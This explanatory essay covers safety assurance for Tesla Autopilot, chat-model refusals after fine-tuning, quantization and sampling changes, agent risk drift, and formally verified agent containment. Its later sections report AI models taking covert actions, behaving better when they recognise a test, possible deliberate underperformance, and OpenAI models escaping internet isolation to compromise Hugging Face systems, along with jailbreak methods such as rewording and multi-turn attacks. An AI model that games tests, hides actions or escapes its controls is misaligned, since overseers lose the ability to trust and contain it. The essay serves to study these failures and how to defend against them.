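Driver monitoring replaces the assumption that the driver is watching with a condition that the car checks. Sensors in the steering wheel detect the driver's hands, and in some cars a cabin camera tracks the driver's face. If the driver fails the check, the car gives warnings and eventually turns the automation off. This is an improvement because engineers can record how often drivers fail the check and redesign the system in response.

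But the safety argument now also assumes that a driver who passes the attention check is able to respond, and that when a driver fails it, the car gets the driver's attention back or slows down safely in time to avoid a crash.

The early Autopilot crashes are evidence against the first of these. In the 11 emergency-scene crashes with detailed data, the cars recorded every driver's hands as on the wheel before impact, which met Tesla's criteria. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention warning until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine gave none at all during their final period of Autopilot use. In a wider set of 43 crashes with detailed logs, 37 drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second.

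Checking drivers' eyes as well as their hands would be better, but it would not solve the problem, because a driver can watch the road and still fail to brake. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. Neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented this. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. Drivers may expect less danger on a test track than on a road, so 28% is not an estimate of the crash rate in traffic.

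Monitoring can also warn drivers too late. In 90 of the 109 frontal crashes, the hazard was visible for less than 10 seconds. If a monitor allowed 10 seconds of inattention before its first warning, a driver who looked away just as the hazard appeared would have crashed before the warning. A stricter monitor would catch more of these lapses but would also give more false alarms, which annoy drivers and may lead them to ignore warnings or look for ways around them.

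### The recall and the question of whether it worked

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, covering every version of Autosteer up to that point. The remedy was a software update that did not require a garage visit. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists the remedy's five parts and several doubts about them.

| Problem | What the update changed | Doubt or limit |
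|---|---|---|
| Drivers not noticing that Autosteer is off | Optional single-pull activation, under which an accidental override also cancels cruise control, so the car visibly slows | Off by default on cars already sold; drivers can switch it off again, even while driving |
| Use away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and similar controls | Drivers can still engage it there |
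| Drivers disengaging as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and timing |
| Drivers disengaging later | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on the cabin camera | Acts only after repeated lapses |
| Warnings too easy to miss | Larger text, placed higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

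The update therefore made the check on the driver stricter but left the basic argument unchanged. When NHTSA's engineers tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference from the old software in when the warnings began.

NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024 and opened a query the same day into whether the remedy worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars. Nine were frontal, six involved loss of grip and five followed an accidental override, so the update had eliminated none of the three patterns. But without the miles driven, this count can't show whether crashes had become rarer. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, so that crash rates could be compared.

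That question still seems to have no public answer. CBT News, reporting on a separate Tesla investigation that began in October 2025, described Autopilot as still under investigation. Incomplete installation can't explain any remaining problem, since NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 cars, almost 99%, had the update by January 2026.

In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars (Electrek, 2026). Buyers who want the car to steer must now pay for Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires supervision. In March NHTSA upgraded one of its investigations of that system to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The analysis examines whether the system detects poor visibility and how it warns the driver (NHTSA,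 2026), so the safety argument again depends partly on the driver's response.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this from individual crashes. US manufacturers must report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact, but Tesla redacts much of what it files. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched one such report to a fatal crash in Missouri in April 2025. Police had said the car went off the road. Tesla reported that driver assistance was on but blacked out the narrative, so a reader can't tell whether the driver was watching. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described similar gaps in the records of three more crashes.

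### Tesla's reply

Tesla said it agreed to the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It holds that the driver operates the vehicle and is responsible for it whenever Autosteer is on. The recall report says the controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" but still attributes the misuse to the driver.

Tesla's main evidence is its crash rate. Its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2024 gave one crash per 7.08 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, against one per 1.29 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it. If the two groups of miles were comparable, this would be strong evidence that supervised automation prevents far more crashes than complacency causes.

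Miles driven with Autosteer differ from miles driven without it. Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, where cars in general crash less often per mile, and drivers may switch it off in difficult conditions. NHTSA adds that Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices went off, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police involve an airbag. This undercount distorts comparisons between Tesla and the national average more than comparisons between two groups of Teslas. To show whether Autosteer reduces crashes, Tesla would need to publish crash rates with and without it for similar roads, weather and drivers.

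Autopilot could reduce crashes overall even if drivers failed to supervise it when supervision was needed. A lower average crash rate would therefore support the claim that a car is safer with the system than without it, but not the original argument that the driver will catch the system's mistakes.

### Foreseeable misuse in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses the same issue in its general rules for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure. It defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A driver who stops watching a car that usually drives well would fit that definition.

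Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and then give users information and, where appropriate, training. An instruction in the manual to pay attention is therefore not enough if a better design could have kept people engaged.

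Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a provider could satisfy a literal reading of it by telling people about automation bias without measuring whether they then supervise any better. The drivers in the test-track experiment had been told about the system's limits, and more than a quarter of the 76 still crashed.

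Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The Act does not specify how much inattention a system must tolerate.

These articles would not apply directly to Autopilot. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws, and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For the systems the articles do cover, the duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported that month, and the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment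 software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

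## Refusals in chat models after the model or its use changes

Companies that release chat models rely on them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or violence, and can test whether they do. An evaluator sends the model harmful requests, and a person or another model judges whether each reply gives the help requested. The resulting refusal rate is for one version of the model, with particular settings, on one set of requests. After the test, developers update and compress the model, and users write requests that no evaluator thought of.

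### What a clean test supports

Suppose a model fails to refuse with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures per million harmful requests.

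Public tests are too small to rule out low failure rates. SORRY-Bench, a common test of refusals, has 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. A model that refused all 440 could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.7%, and a model that refused all ten in a category could still have a failure rate of up to 26% in that category (both figures are 95% upper confidence bounds).

The 3/n bound also requires independent trials, so ten versions of one request count for less than ten different requests. The judge has to notice the failures too. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) reports that an automated judge found harmful content in 21.1% of one model's replies, whereas the human labels implied 38.3%. Most importantly, the model has to be the one that was tested, and the requests in real use have to resemble those in the test.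 If either has changed, the bound applies only to the old conditions.

### Further training on harmless data

Companies often adapt a chat model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on examples of that task. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B (about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters), on two general question-and-answer datasets with no safety-related questions. They trained for five passes through the data and repeated each run with five random seeds. For every combination of model and dataset, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model fulfilled.

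The random seed also affected the results. One version of Llama fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests after four passes with one seed, and 82% with another. A developer who repeats the same fine-tuning recipe with a different seed can't assume that the earlier safety result still applies.

Fraser and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which did far less damage. The damage therefore seems to come from something new in the content or style of the training answers, not from retraining itself.

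*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, tracked the task accuracy and safety of four models during fine-tuning. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data, then less common. By the end, the two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was less safe on average.

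Some of the measurements were unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated judge called many of these replies unsafe, although the models had become useless on such requests rather than dangerous. Conclusions also changed with the choice of test and judge.

Harmless fine-tuning can also make larger models less safe. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports harmfulness scores of 0.20 to 0.30 for models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters after one pass through a harmless dataset, substantially higher than their original scores. The training was fairly aggressive, with a learning rate 25 times the one Fraser and colleagues used, and it stopped at about the point where Vishnubhotla and colleagues found safety at its worst. Together, the studies suggest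 that harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but that the size of the effect depends on the model, the data and when training stops, so a developer has to measure it each time.

### Compression to lower precision

A model's parameters, or weights, usually take 16 bits each. To run a model on a laptop or phone, people often use *quantization*, which rounds each weight to one of 16 values so that it takes only 4 bits. The compressed copy is about a quarter of the size and nearly as capable, and often someone other than the developer who tested the original makes it.

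Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and quantization format to see whether a quantized copy that still writes well also still refuses. In nine combinations, text quality, measured by the similarity between the model's replies and reference texts, held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows five of the nine.

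| Model | Compression method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A developer who checked only quality might have approved all five. Other formats did much less harm. In Q4_K_M, the most common 4-bit format of the llama.cpp software, the judged refusal rate changed by at most 2.7 points, though Kadadekar's full protocol still rejected one of the six models in that format.

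Kaya's study helps explain why the results vary so much. It compared the original and compressed versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on identical requests. It also tested 8-bit copies, which are so close to the originals that they should behave the same. These copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual requests, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates barely moved. Counting changed verdicts would therefore have exaggerated the effect of compression.

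The 4-bit copies did change the overall rates, in opposite directions:

- Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 manipulative requests before compression and 34.8% after. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had become more cautious without becoming better at recognising harm.
- Qwen2.5 3B became less safe in a test where the researcher supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and the model had to continue. According to the automated judge, it went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Human labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6.0 to 33.4.
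- Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then altered the weights in other ways. Random errors of the same size as the real rounding error sometimes moved the rates by several points, but their effects averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the direction of the effect, and scaling it up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion. With half of the real error, Llama complied 5.8 points less often, although its score on a standard capability measure was almost unchanged.

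Kaya's results suggest that we can't say how large a change to a model's weights its refusals will tolerate, because two changes of equal size can have opposite effects on refusals. The name of the quantization method doesn't predict the effect any better. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal rate of Llama 3.2 3B fell by 22.7 points under AWQ, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model did not reproduce even the shift that ordinary 4-bit rounding caused. The two studies used different software and different requests.

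### Changed sampling settings

The software that runs a language model picks each token using the model's probabilities, and its main setting is *temperature*. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. At a temperature T above 0, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, rescales the results to add up to 1, and picks a token at random using these new probabilities.

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model's reply to some harmful request begins with a refusal 99% of the time and with compliance 1% of the time. At temperature 0.7 the chance of compliance falls to 0.14%. At temperature 0 it is zero, so an evaluator could repeat the test 3,000 times without seeing a failure, but the resulting 3/n bound on the failure rate would not apply at temperature 1.

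Measurements confirm that a single run can mislead. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the average flip rate between repeated runs of the same request was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. In theory there should be no flips at temperature 0, and Kaya got identical text when repeating 100 replies, so the 7.8% may come from the software that served the models or from the judge. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased the average rate of harmful compliance for the Llama models that Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned, but made no clear difference for the Mistral models.

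Randomness in a model's replies also helps a persistent user. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, someone who tries five times has a 41% chance of at least one compliant reply. In *The Instability of Safety*, the median number of attempts expected before compliance was two, across 454 pairs of request and model in which the model had complied at least once. Because this median excludes requests that a model always refused, it understates the number of attempts a typical request would take.

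Some models have a setting that makes them reason at length before they answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares a Qwen3 model with this setting on and off, which isolates the setting's effect because the weights stay the same. But its audit collects only one reply per request, so it can't distinguish requests that a model always refuses from those it usually refuses.

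### Reworded requests and long conversations

Testers write most harmful requests plainly. SORRY-Bench also includes versions reworded in other styles, but Fraser and colleagues, like many evaluators, used only the plain ones. Rewording can matter more than any change to the model. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) changed only the grammar of a set of harmful requests, the share GPT-4o fulfilled rose from 1% to 88%, with up to 20 attempts at rewording each request. They also found that adding examples of this kind of rewording to the training data largely fixed the problem, but it is unknown how many other kinds would work.

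Kaya's figures for smaller models follow the same pattern. The original Qwen2.5 3B almost never complied with 562 plainly worded harmful requests, while Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of requests that used tactics collected from real users. The gap overstates the effect of wording, because the models differ and some requests in the second set were fairly mild.

Most safety tests consist of one request and one reply, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a helpline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts but, after many messages over a long time, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI said it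 was working to make the safeguards hold up in long conversations.

The statement included no failure rates, and independent figures come mainly from deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had people try over several messages to get harmful content from models with added defences. They succeeded more than 70% of the time, while automated single-message attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences. These people were trying to get past the defences, so the result doesn't measure how quickly refusals weaken in an ordinary long conversation.

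A model is more likely to fail at least once in a longer conversation, even if its failure rate stays constant. At a rate of 0.1% per reply, the chance of at least one failure in 200 risky exchanges is 18%. If the rate rises during the conversation, the chance is higher.

### Agents and small lapses that accumulate

Refusal tests cover agents poorly because agents use tools, for example to read files and send emails, and a sequence of steps may be unacceptable even if each step is acceptable. An agent that reads customer records, writes a summary and emails it to the wrong people has leaked data without receiving a harmful request.

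Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, measured how such sequences develop in 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office tasks, covering data handling, system administration, communication and debugging. After each step, they assigned the run one of five risk levels, based on the most sensitive data the agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. A run reached the highest level, a violation, if for example the agent had seen sensitive data and then made an irreversible network request, such as sending an email.

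Dhodapkar and Pishori then estimated how often a run moved from one level to another in a single step. From the "mild" level, 74% of steps stayed at mild, 13% rose to "elevated", and 13% went straight to a violation (95% interval 11% to 16%). At these rates, the chance of a violation rises to about 24% after two steps, because 13% of the runs still at mild and 7% of those at elevated go to a violation in the second step. They calculate that it reaches 46.3% within five steps.

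The average conceals large differences between tasks:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and research | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 |

Mixing the task types also makes the mild level look more dangerous over five steps than the "critical" level, which is two higher (46.3% against 29.5%). This happens because most runs at the mild level come from communication tasks, where violations are most common. An evaluator who tested an agent mainly on debugging would get a reassuring number but learn almost nothing about its use for correspondence.

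The 100% figure probably overstates the danger. The labels are based on which tools the agent used, so they don't show whether it removed the sensitive details before sending the email. In a task that requires the agent to read customer records and then write to the client, nearly any successful run may count as a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge this. Their finding that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left running follows from how they built the model, in which risk tends to rise and a run can never leave the violation level. Real agents stop when they finish their tasks, so they may never reach that point.

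The transition rates are still useful for deciding when to intervene. A monitor that looked up the current risk for the type of task caught 36 of 38 violations in held-out runs, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs. A model that judged each step separately caught about half of the violations and raised three times as many false alarms. The monitor works only for types of task that someone has already measured.

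### Why the start of the reply matters

One mechanism could explain why fine-tuning, compression and sampling settings all affect refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2025) proposed that refusal training mostly shapes the first few tokens of a reply. A model trained this way learns to open with an apology, and a refusal naturally follows. If anything leads it to open differently, the rest of its training makes it likely to go on and answer the request.

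On this account, a tiny change in behaviour can have a large effect. The first section's worst-case bound on total variation is far too pessimistic for most text, but it may be close to accurate for the opening words of a reply to a harmful request.

Qwen2.5 3B almost never complied when it generated its own opening, but produced harmful content far more often when Kaya started the reply with eight compliant tokens. Compressing Llama 3.2 3B changed how often it complied when it generated its own opening, but not when Kaya supplied the opening for the same requests. Kadadekar found that the copies that lost the most refusals also tended to have more varied refusal openings.

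Other results suggest that the explanation is incomplete. Even after eight compliant tokens, only about 38% of Qwen's replies were harmful according to human labels, so something later in the reply was often still stopping it. Kadadekar found that compressed models' uncertainty about their first token did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others. Researchers have also found a direction in a model's internal activations that governs refusal, but Kadadekar found it almost unchanged in every compressed copy, including those that had stopped refusing. Kaya found that compression pushed activations along this direction, but also did so in copies whose behaviour had not changed. Neither first-token uncertainty nor measurements of the refusal direction can yet replace testing what the model does.

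*SafeTune* (2026), a software library for repairing models after fine-tuning, draws on a related explanation, in which safety depends on a small part of the weights and training for a new task overwrites that part. The two explanations are compatible, since the overwritten weights could be the ones that shape the opening of a response.

If refusals are shallow, an obvious remedy is to train models to stop partway through a harmful reply. *Deep alignment* does this, but *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that it often made models refuse more than 10% of harmless questions, including ordinary mathematics and general knowledge. The paper's own method kept such refusals close to zero. Another approach is to prune the weights that produce harmful text. In the experiment on models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the researchers also pruned copies of the models before fine-tuning them. The pruned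 copies' harmfulness scores were 88%, 59% and 32% lower than those of the ordinary models after the same fine-tuning. The benefit was smaller for larger models, though the smallest model also came from a different family than the other two.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these measurements assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, and OpenAI examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

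But the model's written reasoning often included remarks that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added more of these remarks to the reasoning, and more common when they removed them. So part of the improvement may exist only in tests. During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model recognised a test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

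The effect on a clean record is easy to calculate. Suppose the model always behaves well in the share r of trials where it recognises a test, and never suspects one in real use. Only (1 − r) × n of the trials then carry any information, so the upper bound rises from 3/n to

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 20.6% of tests (r = 20.6%), a bound of 0.1% loosens slightly, to 0.13%. If it recognises 95%, the bound becomes 2%, and if it recognises every test, there is no bound. The true value of r is also uncertain, since a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

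The 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests, reports that Apollo Research examined an early version. The model recognized that it was being tested so often that Apollo judged it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### DeepMind's safety case and the next version

Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case in 2025 for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that to cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, which means knowing enough about its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it, to act on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both, so they concluded that it was almost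 certainly incapable of causing severe harm this way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for weaknesses in this argument that took about four person-months. The reviewers found that nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model notices that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so they are far from independent trials for the 3/n bound. The safety case also offered no evidence against deliberate underperformance, which would be easier for a model that recognises it is being tested. The reviewers judged the results moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviours tested, but only weak evidence that a deployed system with tools, memory and access to company software would lack the underlying abilities.

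The reviewers also argued that test results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next. Developers update models continually between major releases, and unless they control those changes and repeat the tests, the evidence applies only to the version tested. The safety case was meant to hold for "immediate successors" within four months, but it did not define a measurable condition under which it would lapse. This particularly concerned the reviewers because DeepMind was working to strengthen some of the abilities whose absence the safety case relied on. Planning, creative problem-solving and awareness of context all make an assistant more useful.

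The reviewers add that safety engineers in other industries typically want failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take three billion trials without a failure on each version, far more than any testing programme runs.

Their criticism is limited because they worked mainly from DeepMind's published paper and could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research. They describe the gaps as typical of the whole field and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

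Developers mainly respond by testing again. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the level of ability it considers dangerous. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below a threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled round of tests will also stay below the dangerous level. This margin is sensible as long as abilities do not jump between rounds. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers also state in advance which events require a new assessment, such as an update to the model, a sudden gain in ability or a wider deployment. Lee and colleagues propose software that rebuilds the safety case automatically whenever the developer changes or retests the system.

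*Regression testing*, in which a developer repeats old tests after every change, would catch many of the failures in this section, including the compressed models that still wrote well but had stopped refusing. It takes many trials, because the 3/n bound has to be established again for each new version. Kadadekar tried a quicker screen that measures how much the standard wording of a model's refusals has changed. It cleared 23 of 45 compressed copies as low risk and sent the rest for full tests, including all ten that had lost many refusals but little quality. Kadadekar calibrated the screen on these same 45 copies, though, so a developer would have to recalibrate it before relying on it for other models or software. Regression testing also can't reveal failures on requests that the old tests didn't include.

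## An agent confined by a formally verified boundary

A developer has to test a model's refusals again after every update because earlier results apply only to the version tested. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) instead prove a property of the software that surrounds the model. The proof holds whatever the model does, so fine-tuning, compression and hostile prompts cannot invalidate it.

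They compare this with the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which fall under gravity if operators lose active control, whatever the cause. The shields described earlier for drones and cars also work even if the controller is untrustworthy, but they need a model of how the vehicle moves. The boundary around Moon and Varshney's agent only has to check whether a requested action obeys a rule.

### The software and its rules

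A language model produces only text. An *agentic framework* is ordinary software that turns the text into actions, such as opening a file or calling a tool, and returns the results to the model. Moon and Varshney chose PocketFlow, a very small framework in which an agent is a graph. Each node does one job and outputs an action label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. Larger frameworks, such as LangChain, run on a similar loop.

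The proof covers an interface with four types of action. The model can fill in details, such as which file to read, but it has no way to express a fifth type. The framework then applies three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside a designated workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may not take more than a set number of steps.

If the model requests something that breaks a rule, the framework registers an event with no external effect and the action doesn't happen.

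### What the proof establishes

Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks mathematical claims about code. They represent the AI as a procedure that returns an action but has no body. The verifier has no information about how the procedure chooses, so it must account for every action the type permits, which programmers call *havoc*.

The step limit shows why the proof requires no knowledge of the AI. Suppose the limit is 20. The counter starts at 0, and the framework allows another step only while the counter is below 20. If the counter is at most 20 before an action, it is at most 20 afterwards, whichever action the AI chose. By induction, the counter never exceeds 20 in any run.

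The full proof relates two descriptions of the framework, a short abstract model and a detailed one that follows the real loop. Each takes a state s and an action a, and produces an event e at the boundary and a new state s′. Safety is a condition on all four, written Π(s, a, e, s′). The verifier checks that:

1. every step of the abstract model satisfies its safety condition, for every possible sequence of actions;
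2. the two descriptions start in corresponding states;
3. whenever they are in corresponding states and the detailed one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step with the same action, producing a corresponding event and a corresponding new state;
4. if the abstract step in such a pair is safe, so is the detailed one.

For any AI and any run of the detailed description, the abstract model can follow the run step by step when given the same actions (2 and 3). All the abstract model's steps are safe (1), so all the detailed steps are safe (4). The argument also covers an AI that chooses at random, because each run is still one particular sequence of actions.

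No amount of testing could give this result, since n trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 3/n. But the theorem concerns events in a mathematical description. To apply it to a working system, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and corresponds to an event in the description. The guarantee therefore still depends on assumptions, but they now concern engineering, not the AI's behaviour.

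The program that runs is Python code that the Dafny compiler generates from the verified source, so the proof doesn't cover an agent built on the ordinary PocketFlow package. Users also have to trust the verifier, the compiler, the rules themselves, and the small amount of code that converts the model's text into one of the four action types. Moon and Varshney tested the generated Python with mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones. The test can find compiler errors, but it can't detect an effect that the program fails to record.

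### Checking that the specification is not empty

A verifier will accept a specification that requires nothing. This matters here because Moon and Varshney had language models (two versions of Anthropic's Claude) write most of the specification and proof. Writing these by hand takes so much specialist work that few people formally verify ordinary software.

An AI that can see the code when it writes a specification may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. If the code read any file on request, the AI might write a specification that permits reading any file. Moon and Varshney therefore used an *information barrier*, in which the AI that derives the safety property is given a description of the interface and a template for the property, but not the implementation. A later step builds the model of the code and cannot change the property.

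The result has to pass three tests, or gates, before the final verification:

- *Resolution*: the Dafny code must parse and have consistent types within 30 seconds.
- *Vacuity*: the program strips the proof of nearly all its content, and the stripped version must fail verification. If it passed, the specification would be demanding almost nothing.
- *Discrimination*: an AI inserts a plausible mistake into the proof, and that version must fail too.

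Moon and Varshney ran the process on two PocketFlow agents, with and without the barrier. Every path through both agents passed all three gates and the final verification, and each path took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. The experiments did not measure how much useful work an agent can do inside the boundary.

The second agent exposed a serious weakness in the gates. It answers questions by looking up documents, and its designers intended it to read only those on an approved list. The template had fields for file reads and tool calls but none for documents. With the barrier, the AI treated each document lookup as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools restricted the documents as intended. Without the barrier, the AI could see that a lookup was not a tool call, and it left the list of tool calls empty. The statement "every tool call is on the approved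 list" was then true because there were no tool calls, and the proof did not restrict which documents the agent read.

Both versions passed every gate because the gates don't test the part of the proof that had become empty. Moon and Varshney conclude that passing the gates is necessary but not sufficient. They propose also checking that each safety rule applies to something that can happen in a run. Until someone adds this check, a person has to compare the specification with what the agent does, which is feasible for four types of action but much harder for a framework with dozens.

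### What the proof leaves open

The most obvious gap is effects that bypass the interface. If the agent can reach the network or the file system by another route, the theorem doesn't apply to what it does there. Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a route the designers overlooked, which makes effect exclusivity harder to maintain.

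In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI mentions no formal proof for those controls, so the incident doesn't contradict the theorem, but it is strong evidence against taking effect exclusivity for granted.

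Faults below the interface can also defeat the boundary. The proof doesn't cover errors in Python, the operating system or the hardware, and its description of the framework leaves out timing and programs that run at the same time. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that existed for nearly a decade before it became known in April 2026. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified framework inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the damage from such faults. A sandbox is conventional software that nobody has fully verified, so it makes an escape less likely but doesn't extend the proof.

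A specification may also miss the hazard. The office agent from the previous section can leak customer records by email without breaking any of the three PocketFlow rules, provided the records are in the workspace and the email tool is on the approved list. Moon and Varshney's method could handle a better rule, such as one that restricts who may receive an email after the agent has opened customer records, but someone must first think to specify it.

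Even the rule about files can allow more than intended. The formal statement requires each path the agent reads to start with the path of the workspace. If the workspace is /data/work and the configuration omits the final slash, a file in /data/workers also satisfies the rule. A developer can easily fix this, but the verifier won't detect it, because the specification defines what counts as correct.

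The approved list can also undo the guarantee. If it includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the agent can do almost anything with one permitted call. Moon and Varshney accept this and conclude that developers should keep interfaces narrow. But coding agents are useful largely because they can run arbitrary programs.

*Tether* (2026) addresses this difficulty by checking what a program does rather than what the agent asked for. It first runs each proposed action in a temporary sandbox, infers the action's effects from its requests to the operating system, and lets the action proceed only if those effects comply with the policy. The policy can depend on earlier steps, for example by forbidding network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. In tests on coding tasks, *Tether* blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked fewer than 5% of harmless cases. This result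 does not cover attacks outside that scope, and the design relies on the sandbox to contain whatever runs inside it.

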